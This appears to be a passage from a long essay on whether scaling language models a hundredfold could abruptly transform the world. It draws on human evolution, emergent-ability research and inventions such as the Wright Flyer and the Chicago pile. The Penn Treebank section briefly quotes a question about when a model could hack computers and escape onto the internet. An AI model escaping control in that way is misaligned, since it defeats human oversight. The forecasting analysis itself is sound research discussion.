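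Culture lets people start from what earlier generations learned. Real cultures are complicated, but a simple model shows how this could create a threshold. Suppose each generation retains a fraction *r* of what the previous one knew and adds a fixed amount, *a*. Knowledge then levels off at *a*/(1 − *r*), which is ten times *a* when *r* is 0.9 and a hundred times *a* when *r* is 0.99. If nothing is lost (*r* = 1), it grows without limit. A species that became slightly better at teaching and copying could therefore end up with far more knowledge, without a sudden change in the brain or any individual becoming much cleverer.

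The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that much of humans' success came from cultural evolution and the "collective brains" that people form together, rather than from raw intelligence.

Unlike early humans, language models learn from human writing from the start of training. Ngo also argued that people can supply abilities that AI still lacks, so each improvement in AI affects the world by adding to what people and machines already do together. Early humans had no other species to fill in for them in this way, and Ngo argued that they would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

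Yudkowsky answered that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth parts. Culture was one threshold in human history. He expected AI development to have others, and thought it a mistake to conclude that it would have none just because nobody knows yet how it will go. He also argued that people can run more and more AI and connect the copies far more closely than human brains can connect, an advantage early humans lacked. Ngo objected that it was hard at the time to give a neural network more computation while it was running. That objection has weakened since 2021, because developers now train models to reason at length before they answer.

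Yudkowsky is right that removing one threshold does not remove all of them. But he does not identify the next threshold or connect it to a model's size, so his answer lends little support to the hundredfold argument.

Ngo's point about human help is limited, because such help smooths the early stages of automation but could make the last stage more abrupt. Suppose a project consists of ten equally long tasks done one after another, and AI does nine of them instantly. The project goes only ten times faster, because the human task still takes as long as before. When AI can do the tenth task too, this limit on speed disappears all at once.

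### Was it size or a better design?

The example supports Yudkowsky's objection that somebody must find a key insight first if a new design made humans different, but it is closer to the hundredfold argument if size was the main cause. Ajeya Cotra asked Christiano and Yudkowsky which it was. Christiano guessed that the difference between chimpanzees and humans was primarily size, together with changes of the kind already happening among primates. Yudkowsky found that hard to believe.

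One of his reasons was that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex, which is important for planning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest. Neuron counts do not support this. Herculano-Houzel and Mariana Gabi compared humans with seven other primates and found that all of them have about 8% of their cortical neurons in the prefrontal region, as Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark* reports. But the seven included no chimpanzees or other apes, only macaques, a baboon and smaller primates. The result also doesn't show whether human prefrontal neurons have more connections.

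Yudkowsky also argued that if more brain tissue reliably brought more intelligence, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long before humans did, because an extra unit of brain tissue uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy. He concluded that hominids had inherited better algorithms, which made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

Shulman tried to estimate whether intelligence was simply less useful to large animals. Among humans, he said, IQ correlates with job success at perhaps 0.6 for scientists and 0.2 for simple manual work. For elephants or orcas, which have no hands, he supposed the correlation might be 0.1 or 0.05, making extra intelligence four to ten times less useful. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a human, and an orca more than 60 times. If energy use grows as mass to the power 3/4, they use about 16 and 22 times as much energy. A brain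 of a given size would then take a much smaller share of their energy, which would more than offset the smaller benefit, so this calculation doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's puzzle. The inputs are guesses, and Shulman said the explanations he had found were not fully satisfying.

He also pointed to changes in how efficiently animals build brains. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, so ten times the neurons require about 40 times the mass. In primates the exponent is 1.1, so ten times the neurons require less than 13 times the mass. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain therefore has more than three times as many cortical neurons as a capybara's 76-gram brain. Alexander explains in *Neurons And Intelligence* that larger animals usually have larger neurons, but that primates are largely an exception. Dense packing also shortens the distance signals must travel.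 Birds also pack their neurons densely, but in a cortex-like structure organised quite differently from a mammal's, which suggests that high intelligence doesn't depend on one layout.

The magazine Sapiens dates the change in primate brain organisation to more than 60 million years ago, long before the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans separated. This fits Yudkowsky's clarification, when questioned, that his view did not require one great innovation between chimpanzees and humans, although he expected many smaller changes. He was more certain of an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and hominids.

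Cotra argued, uncomfortably for him, that if evolution found the important design early and then enlarged it, the corresponding discovery in AI might also have been made already. She suggested that it might be the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter. AI could then already be at the stage where enlarging models improves them. In that case, the analogy no longer gives a reason to expect that another great discovery must come first, though other evidence might.

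Food supply may have mattered as much as brain design in the step from ape to human brains. Ngo's blog post *Neurons all the way down* (2018) reports Herculano-Houzel's finding that apes have smaller brains than their body size would predict for a primate, because their diets cannot support larger ones. She thinks cooking later gave human ancestors the energy for larger brains. On that account, cooking removed a resource limit on brain size, much as a larger budget allows a developer to train a larger model.

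Evidence from people supports brain size as one cause among several. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the ability tests, so brain volume statistically accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation (the correlation squared). Christiano extrapolated the differences among humans down to a chimpanzee-sized brain and got about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. He took this to suggest that size could explain much of the gap. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 are a bad comparison because they mostly have damaged brains rather than small healthy ones. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the range of normal human brains, so it can't show that the trend continues.

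### One case in which several things changed

Shulman thought genes might also affect intelligence through curiosity, the motivation to follow long chains of thought, and the length of childhood. He compared brain size to a model's size, experience to its training data, and motivation to the rewards used in training. He leaned towards this view but did not think anyone had clearly established it.

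The effect of a longer childhood is especially hard to separate from that of a larger brain. Human babies are helpless and depend on others for years, which is unusual among primates. *What Came First* (Grossmann, 2026) describes the long-dominant view that this slow development is a metabolic consequence of having a large brain, and asks whether long childhoods might have come first. Either way, humans acquired both more neurons and more time to learn. If learning time only doubled while neuron count tripled, the equivalent of training compute rose about sixfold, so neuron counts alone understate the change.

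Science and technology also arrived long after the growth in brain size. Humans have had brains of roughly modern size for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they had no writing. Henrich and Patel discuss why human brains have been shrinking. Larger brains may have been necessary for what came later, but the changes that gave humans control of the planet accumulated over thousands of generations in which their brains hardly grew.

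Christiano persuaded Alexander not to give the analogy much weight. That seems right for predictions about when or how suddenly AI will change the world. The human case does show that a modest change to an ape can eventually have enormous effects, so nobody can rule out a threshold on principle. But it is a single case, chosen because people already knew the outcome. It also involved changes in brain size, learning time and culture, whereas a hundredfold increase in parameters reproduces only the change in size.

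## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Language models are better evidence than apes because researchers can train them at many sizes and test each one. Their loss has fallen smoothly as they have grown. For one hundredfold step to matter far more than the others, something besides the loss has to change abruptly. The question of whether this happens came up in a 2021 argument over a standard test of text prediction.

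### The Penn Treebank exchange

Penn Treebank is a collection of English text, much of it from the *Wall Street Journal*, that researchers have long used to compare language models. They usually report *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Some report bits per character instead, which is the loss measured in base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters.

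Matthew Barnett plotted the record scores and found that GPT-3 had jumped only about one or two years ahead of the trend. He took this as support for Christiano's view.

Gwern didn't dispute the line, but denied that anyone could use it to predict a model's abilities. In a comment that Alexander reprints in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he wrote that there is no obvious reason a model at 0.80 bits per character should be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. He asked at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which Barnett's chart didn't show. Gwern also suggested that the overall score could improve smoothly even if individual skills appeared abruptly, because it might combine hundreds or thousands of skills, each with its own steep S-shaped curve. If a thousand skills contributed equally, one that arrived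 overnight would account for 0.1% of the total gain, too little to see on a chart.

Alexander restates the point with an imaginary score that starts at 100 and falls by one a year. The AI is useless at 80 but can take over the world at 79. He also extrapolates the trend to predict a "perplexity of 0.62" around 2027. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so he presumably means bits per character.

Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He called it a shell game to point to a smooth trend in scores beneath abilities that jump, and then tell people to expect gradual abilities. He wrote that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might know which score goes with which ability, but nobody has. Christiano replied that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about revenue, the jobs AI does, or any benchmark in use, and that Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he thought those were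 the wrong ones.

Barnett expected most practical measures to follow perplexity closely. He cited a Google chatbot for which human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity improved. He allowed that arithmetic might be an exception, and he could not name anyone who had predicted in 2018 the model size at which few-shot learning would appear. Another commenter compared the trend to the growth in transistors per chip, which people could not have used to predict when the iPhone would arrive, though they could tell from it that large changes were still coming.

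Gwern seems right that the trend in loss could not show when any particular ability would appear. But the failure to predict an ability isn't evidence that it appeared suddenly, since it could have grown smoothly from a starting point that nobody predicted. To find out whether abilities appear suddenly, researchers had to look at many of them across many model sizes.

### Which abilities appeared, and at what size

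Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected such cases two months after Alexander's essay. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart, performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it. These are some of the entries in their list, with the smallest model that showed each ability:

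| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million | 8.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Gaining from written-out reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
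| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The full list gives a size for 22 abilities, and 21 of them fall between 6 billion and 540 billion parameters. A developer who went straight from a 5.4-billion-parameter model to one a hundred times as large would have seen nearly all of them appear in a single generation. This fits the hundredfold argument well, though it partly reflects which models people had built and tested by 2022. An ability that improves steadily over a tenfold range of sizes will also seem to appear suddenly to anyone who compares only models a hundredfold apart. One participant in the Penn Treebank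 exchange thought this had happened with GPT-3's arithmetic.

General knowledge followed a similar pattern. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters averaged no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

The word-meaning test bears directly on Yudkowsky's objection. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But Google got above chance by enlarging the same kind of one-directional model about ninefold, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

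Other cases in the same survey suggest that better methods can make up for smaller size. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, and it made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different type. OpenAI used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. So the size at which an ability first appears is an upper limit on the size it requires, and later research often lowers that limit.

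On dozens of tasks, even the largest models still did no better than chance. Wei and colleagues considered these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but warned that some abilities might never appear and that others might appear and then level off.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and the tester gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right 6% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 41%, and at 95% it gets 81%. Accuracy per digit can therefore rise steadily while the reported score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

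According to Quanta Magazine, the three Stanford researchers tested this on addition with measures that give partial credit, and found that models got gradually and predictably more digits right as they grew. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage existed only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. Testers usually count only the option the model gives the highest probability. If the right option's probability rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong one's stays at 35%, the score for that question remains zero. It becomes one when the right option passes 35%. Over a large set of questions, the overall score still tends to rise smoothly, but if the questions are about equally hard, many of them can switch from zero to one at nearly the same model size.

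Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. This is unsurprising because loss is −ln *p*, so raising the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. A user would notice only the second change. But Wei and colleagues thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit doesn't arise, and because they still couldn't predict from the improving loss where the score would start to rise sharply.

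nost had described a similar case in 2021. OpenAI researchers had asked models of different sizes about American presidents and reported phases of learning. Models with about 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" to everything, while those with 3 billion understood that the first and second presidents were different people. nost instead gave the models a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at how highly they ranked each correct name. The small models seldom put the right name first, but it was often among their ten best guesses. The knowledge had been building up below the level that the original test could detect.

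Test results also depend on the prompt. In the comments on that post, a researcher who writes as janus reported that a single GPT-3 model sorted lists of five integers correctly 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% when the request looked like Python code documentation. A tester who used the first prompt on a small model and the third on a large one would report a jump in ability that had little to do with size.

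### Why long tasks have thresholds

Even if the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, as the scoring critique holds, they matter for long tasks, because real work often succeeds or fails as a whole. For example, a program with one fatal bug does not run, even if the rest of its code is correct.

If a task has *n* steps and any error ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*.

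| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | about 693 steps |

A modest-looking improvement in accuracy per step, from 90% to 99%, makes success on a 50-step task more than a hundred times as likely. janus used the same calculation with 100 steps to explain why we should expect abrupt changes even if accuracy per token improves smoothly. The length of task a model can complete half the time, shown in the last column, is a smoother measure, growing about tenfold whenever the error rate falls tenfold. Someone tracking that length would see steady progress, even while a product that depended on one particular 50-step job went from almost always failing to working.

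Whether the change in usefulness is real depends on how hard it is to check results and how much damage a failure does. At a 0.5% success rate, a user needs about 194 attempts on average to get one success, and at 60.5%, fewer than two. If a computer can check each result quickly, as it can with some programming problems, even the weaker model may be worth running. If a person has to check every attempt, or if a single failure does serious damage, only the stronger model is useful. Many buyers therefore do face a threshold, but the success rate they need varies.

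Whether a single hundredfold increase in size would be enough for a model to usually complete the 50-step task depends on how quickly errors fall as models grow, which this calculation doesn't show. Suppose the error rate falls by 30% with each hundredfold step, which is about how much Kaplan's power law lowers the loss. Starting from 10%, it would go to 7%, 4.9% and 3.4%, and success on the task would rise from 0.5% to 2.7%, 8% and 17%. Reaching 60% would take between six and seven steps, so the change would be gradual. If errors instead fell tenfold per step, success would reach 60% in one step. Errors fell even faster than that on GPT-3's two-digit sums, but they barely changed on many other tasks. No general law gives the error rate for a task that nobody has tried yet.

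The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. janus argued that this was roughly true of the GPT models of 2021, which continued from their own errors as if they were correct. A system that catches and corrects nine out of ten of its errors raises its accuracy from 90% to 99% without getting larger. Better error checking can therefore bring a task past the threshold just as well as a larger model can.

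nost had not considered the argument before and raised a good question in reply. Writing ordinary text also takes many steps, so why does its quality improve so smoothly? Part of the answer is that an odd choice of word is seldom fatal. Another part is that even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. The multiplication of errors matters only while accuracy per step is passing through the range where *p<sup>n</sup>* changes quickly, and for easy tasks that happens at small sizes. nost thought this might also explain the arithmetic jump. A network may have to carry out a sum as a sequence of operations through its successive layers, with some chance of failure at each.

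### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Some abrupt changes remain when researchers use continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. With four options, spreading probability evenly gives a Brier score of 0.75, and certainty about the right answer gives 0. All three measures stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve.

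That study redefines an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. This definition doesn't depend on size, so a small model with enough training could in principle gain such an ability before a larger model with little training. That is a problem for an argument about parameter counts, though not for one about scaling in general. The new definition also doesn't answer Gwern's complaint, because researchers learned the critical loss for MMLU only after models had passed it.

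*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined the role of chance by training models repeatedly from different random starting numbers. On additions longer than those in training, the results fell into two clusters, roughly models that had learned the method and models that had not. To check that strict scoring had not created the clusters, the researchers switched to a measure that changes continuously, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the clusters remained. If larger models behave the same way, greater size may raise the odds of acquiring an ability without guaranteeing it at a fixed point. A developer who can afford only one very large training run would then see a sudden success or failure that was partly luck.

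*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, and concluded that the model had reorganised internally. The result counts against the idea that bad scoring produces every jump, but a change in a small model's vocabulary is very different from an ability that would transform an economy.

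Researchers still disagree about whether new abilities appear suddenly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the question as contested in October 2026. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that, besides the form of the measure, it matters which measure corresponds to mastering the task. Much of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Both sides can accept that the probability of getting each digit of a sum right rises smoothly, while the probability of getting the whole sum right does not.

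### Can researchers now predict the next ability?

For forecasting, it matters more whether new abilities could have been predicted from smaller models. Researchers have made progress on this since 2022. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews work in which task accuracy follows simple power laws in training compute closely enough to extrapolate, as long as researchers control how the models are trained. These trends often break across the mixture of models that companies release. One remedy is to predict loss from compute and then task performance from loss. Another is to identify groups of tasks on which performance is predictable.

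*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the amount of context in the prompt, as well as compute, to predict task performance. Its formula predicted the performance of versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. These sizes differ by less than a factor of two, so the result is only weak evidence about a hundredfold step.

A more ambitious attempt, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), uses a separate neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. It does this because tasks differ too much for a single formula. As models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The method also worked on types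 of model and tasks it had not been trained on.

These good results weaken Gwern's claim that a falling loss gives no information about abilities in between. But an average can hide a sudden jump on a single task. An error of 60 points on one task and 1.1 points on each of the other 65 would also average 1.99. The method also depends on past accuracy, which provides almost no information where every model so far has scored at chance. The losses on individual tokens might still give a signal there, as they did for the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined. All these methods also need an existing test, and nobody has a benchmark for transformative AI on which small models have gradually improved.

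### How far away are the abilities that matter?

Even if loss fell smoothly and predictably, that would not guarantee that the abilities that matter would appear within the next few hundredfold steps. nost pointed out that most of what people mean by general intelligence might lie in the last tiny part of the loss above the true randomness of text, a difference so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish it from noise. In that case, loss would keep falling as the scaling law predicts for many generations while those abilities stayed out of reach.

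nost also gave a reason to expect gradual improvement. Because of the way loss is calculated, training rewards a model most for repairing its worst weaknesses, so the model becomes passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. Larger models mostly made existing strengths more reliable. GPT-3 could write coherently for longer than GPT-2, but eventually it too produced a summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital. In this account, growth lengthens the stretches between such failures without making the failures any more intelligent.

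A commenter objected that a model must gain an ability for the first time at some point, since a small enough one produces gibberish. nost replied that if "having" an ability means beating chance, then models go from chance to 1% better and then 2% better, and the apparent switch comes from setting a threshold on gradual improvement. The post named GPT-3's arithmetic as the only known exception. nost later added a correction after learning that preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, showed smooth improvement on two tasks and sudden improvement on two others at around 100 billion parameters. Another commenter later pointed out that PaLM had shown jumps on about a quarter of the BIG-Bench tasks.

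So nost underestimated how often scores jump. This hardly weakens the argument about distance, though, because a jump on one test does not show how far away a different ability is. janus agreed that the pace was the main point of disagreement, but argued that the important abilities might be closer than they seemed because so many tasks are all or nothing. For janus, the most important ability was being reliable enough for people to build the model into a larger system that corrects and extends its work. Such a system might suddenly work with a model ten times larger, even if no design, however clever, worked with the smaller one.

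nost remained doubtful. The reply described the models as relying on a compressed memory of an enormous number of texts, which lets them imitate reasoning beyond what they can actually do. There is so much left to memorise that the loss could go on improving for a long time before this weakness showed. The two also discussed an experiment that would help to separate their views, which was to train several models and see whether tasks with many steps depend more on a network's number of layers than on its total number of parameters. If they did, enlarging a model without making it deeper would be a poor way to reach those abilities.

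### Loss, success and effect on the world

People who call progress "sudden" may mean an abrupt change in loss, in success at a task, or in effect on the world. The hundredfold argument depends only on an abrupt change in effect on the world, so smooth scaling curves for loss don't count against it.

A jump in task success does not guarantee an economic effect. GPT-3 went from failing at two-digit addition to doing it perfectly, but this had no noticeable effect on the economy because calculators already existed. Economic effects can also change abruptly without any jump in success. Suppose a customer will buy a system only if it completes a 50-step job at least 90% of the time, which requires 99.8% accuracy per step. At 99.5%, the system completes 78% of jobs and the customer won't buy it, but a slight improvement would lead to a sale.

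But an economy has many customers with different requirements. Some can check results easily and will buy early, while others will wait until the results are nearly perfect. Many abrupt changes can therefore add up to a smooth total, as with Gwern's thousands of skills. Gwern used this reasoning to explain why a smooth loss can hide sudden abilities, but Christiano can equally use it to argue that sudden abilities add up to smoothly growing revenue. During the Penn Treebank exchange, one participant pointed out that revenue from language models had jumped from nothing to something around the time of GPT-3. Barnett answered that this happens with every product when it first goes on sale, and that the revenue curve is usually continuous afterwards.

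The averaging fails if one ability has far more effect than all the others together, or if many thresholds are close together. Yudkowsky expects the first, with the ability being to improve AI or build new weapons. Wei's abilities all appear within a 90-fold range of model sizes, which gives some support to the second, but only for a developer who skips the sizes in between. Other groups built several models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in size.

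## Did decisive inventions come from insight or from making things larger?

An abrupt gain in ability supports the hundredfold argument only if the model's larger size caused it. Yudkowsky objects that decisive inventions come from a key insight instead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with the Wright brothers, who did not build the last failed aeroplane with four times the wingspan, and the Hiroshima bomb, which was not a larger version of an earlier bomb.

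The comparison with wingspans seems to be Alexander's own. Yudkowsky was answering Christiano, who argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that inventions rarely depend on one secret ingredient and asks for good examples of any that did. In the running commentary that opens Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky offers fission weapons, the Wright brothers, the Go program AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and transformers, as well as humans and chimpanzees.

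He claims that the inventors had to discover how to make their inventions work, and that they had little success until they had discovered nearly everything they needed. He writes that the Wrights did build prototypes before their Flyer, but not "prototypes that flew but 80% slower". The historical record supports the first claim better than the second.

### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright built three gliders before the powered Flyer of 1903. In 1901 they made their second glider larger, with about 1.8 times the wing area of the first, but it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested scores of miniature wings and drew up their own tables. The 1902 glider had hardly more wing area than the 1901 one, but its wings were longer and narrower, and it flew far better.

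The Wrights also learned to control the aircraft in three axes. They used an elevator for pitch (nose up or down), twisted the wings for roll (one wing up and the other down) and, from 1902, turned a rudder for yaw (nose left or right). Yudkowsky credits them with focusing on stability, but "control" is more accurate, because the Flyer was unstable and its pilot had to keep correcting it. They enlarged the design again only after solving these problems, giving the Flyer two-thirds more wing area so that it could carry an engine.

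Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, came close to trying the approach that Alexander ridicules. In 1896 he flew an unpiloted steam-powered model with a wingspan of about 14 feet for more than half a mile. He then built a piloted machine with three and a half times the wingspan and an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights'. It crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Langley's design worked at a small size, but enlarging it did not produce an aircraft that a person could fly.

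The Wrights needed new knowledge, but they had a good precursor a year before the Flyer. Their 1902 glider lacked only an engine and propellers. Its longest glide was about 600 feet, while the Flyer covered 120 feet on its first flight and 852 feet on its best that day.

The Flyer also had little immediate effect. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a report on a survey by the research group AI Impacts, puts its top speed at about 30 mph, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. Even if it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. No aeroplane flew the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop until 1919. By then planes were much faster, and the first crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. Sixteen years of steady improvement produced a sudden jump in transatlantic speed once range passed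 a fixed distance. This fits Christiano's view that a real breakthrough is usually weak at first, but it also fits the hundredfold argument, in which steady growth in one quantity brings an abrupt change in another.

### Fission and the Chicago pile

Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, at the end of 1938. Building larger chemical bombs would never have produced a nuclear weapon, because chemical explosives do not release the energy stored in nuclei. Grace rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this figure doubled twice, from 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, another eleven doublings. At the old pace, that increase would have taken more than 5,000 years.

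Size mattered too, as physicists found when they built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, the Chicago pile. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, each stray neutron leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

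neutrons, counting itself. The total is 100 when *k* is 0.99 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. At 1 there is no limit, and above 1 the reaction grows by itself until something stops it.

The value of *k* is the product of two factors. The first is *k*<sub>∞</sub>, the value it would have in an infinitely large pile, which depends on the purity of the materials and how the builders arrange them. The second is the fraction of neutrons that stay in the pile instead of escaping through its surface. A larger pile loses a smaller fraction of its neutrons, so adding material brings *k* closer to *k*<sub>∞</sub> but never above it.

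Enrico Fermi's first large test arrangement of uranium and graphite, in 1941, had a *k*<sub>∞</sub> of about 0.87. A pile built that way could not have sustained a reaction at any size. Fermi's group raised the figure above 1 with purer materials and a better arrangement, and then needed a larger pile. In November 1942 they began stacking graphite and uranium under the stands of a disused football field at the University of Chicago, measuring the neutrons as the pile grew. On 2 December, with 57 layers stacked, they withdrew the control rods and the reaction sustained itself, with *k* at about 1.0006.

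The pile supports both sides, because insight supplied a workable design and added layers then made it critical. Yudkowsky points out that the pile was just short of critical an hour earlier, and he uses the same multiplication factor to illustrate AI that improves itself. In terms of the pile, his objection is that enlarging a language model is like adding layers to the 1941 arrangement. The hundredfold argument assumes that the design is already good enough and only needs to be larger. Fermi could tell these situations apart because he could calculate *k*<sub>∞</sub> from measurements on small piles, but AI researchers have no equivalent measurement for transformative AI.

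Crossing the threshold also had little immediate effect, since the pile first ran at half a watt. The first large production reactor, designed for 250 million watts, started up in September 1944. Making enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb took enormous factories, and the whole project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant calls it a mistake to attribute the suddenness of nuclear weapons entirely to the physics of a supercritical mass, because increasing the production of uranium and plutonium was part of the progress. Another replies that anyone can make a historical jump disappear by choosing a convenient period and measure.

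How large a jump nuclear weapons made depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the jump in energy per unit of weight at about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but finds no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. Cost may matter more to a country deciding what to buy, while weight matters more to an air force that can send only one plane. Christiano conceded that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost anything else, though he thought it took a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars to make nuclear weapons a significantly better buy than conventional ones.

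### AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It combined techniques researchers already knew, using neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search through possible continuations to choose between moves. Yudkowsky himself says that AlphaGo contained very little innovation over earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in Go. So AlphaGo is a poor example of a key insight, even though its success was sudden.

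How far it broke the trend is less clear. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano measured progress in "stones", the rating gap between neighbouring amateur grades. Go programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By DeepMind's estimate, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the best program of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more computation during play. On these figures, that version was roughly on trend.

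Its successor was well ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano calls it AlphaZero, though the results he cites are for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It was about 3,200 points above the 2012 program on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put the program 11 years ahead. Christiano attributed at least two of those years to extra hardware during play and thought DeepMind's method overstated gaps between the strongest players. He started the conversation estimating a lead of five or six years and ended it with a best guess of ten. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure of strength in hindsight to make the result look predictable, but Christiano's graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

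Christiano attributed the jump to an increase in investment. Go had attracted very little money, and the best programs were often written by one person, before a large, well-funded laboratory took up the problem. If he is right, an AI company should find it much harder to repeat AlphaGo's success in a field where its rivals already spend heavily.

AlphaFold 2 is better evidence for insight. It predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Every two years, researchers test such programs on structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, typical accuracy had been about 40 out of 100 or lower for a decade. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Size cannot explain the improvement, because AlphaFold 2 has only about 93 million parameters, one-sixteenth as many as GPT-2. But there was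 no single discovery. Yudkowsky credits many ingredients and DeepMind's unusual skill at combining them.

In his view, AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures, while the first version was not. Christiano guessed in 2021 that its value was pretty small. That guess may still be right about its financial value, but it looks poor about its scientific value, since two of AlphaFold 2's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

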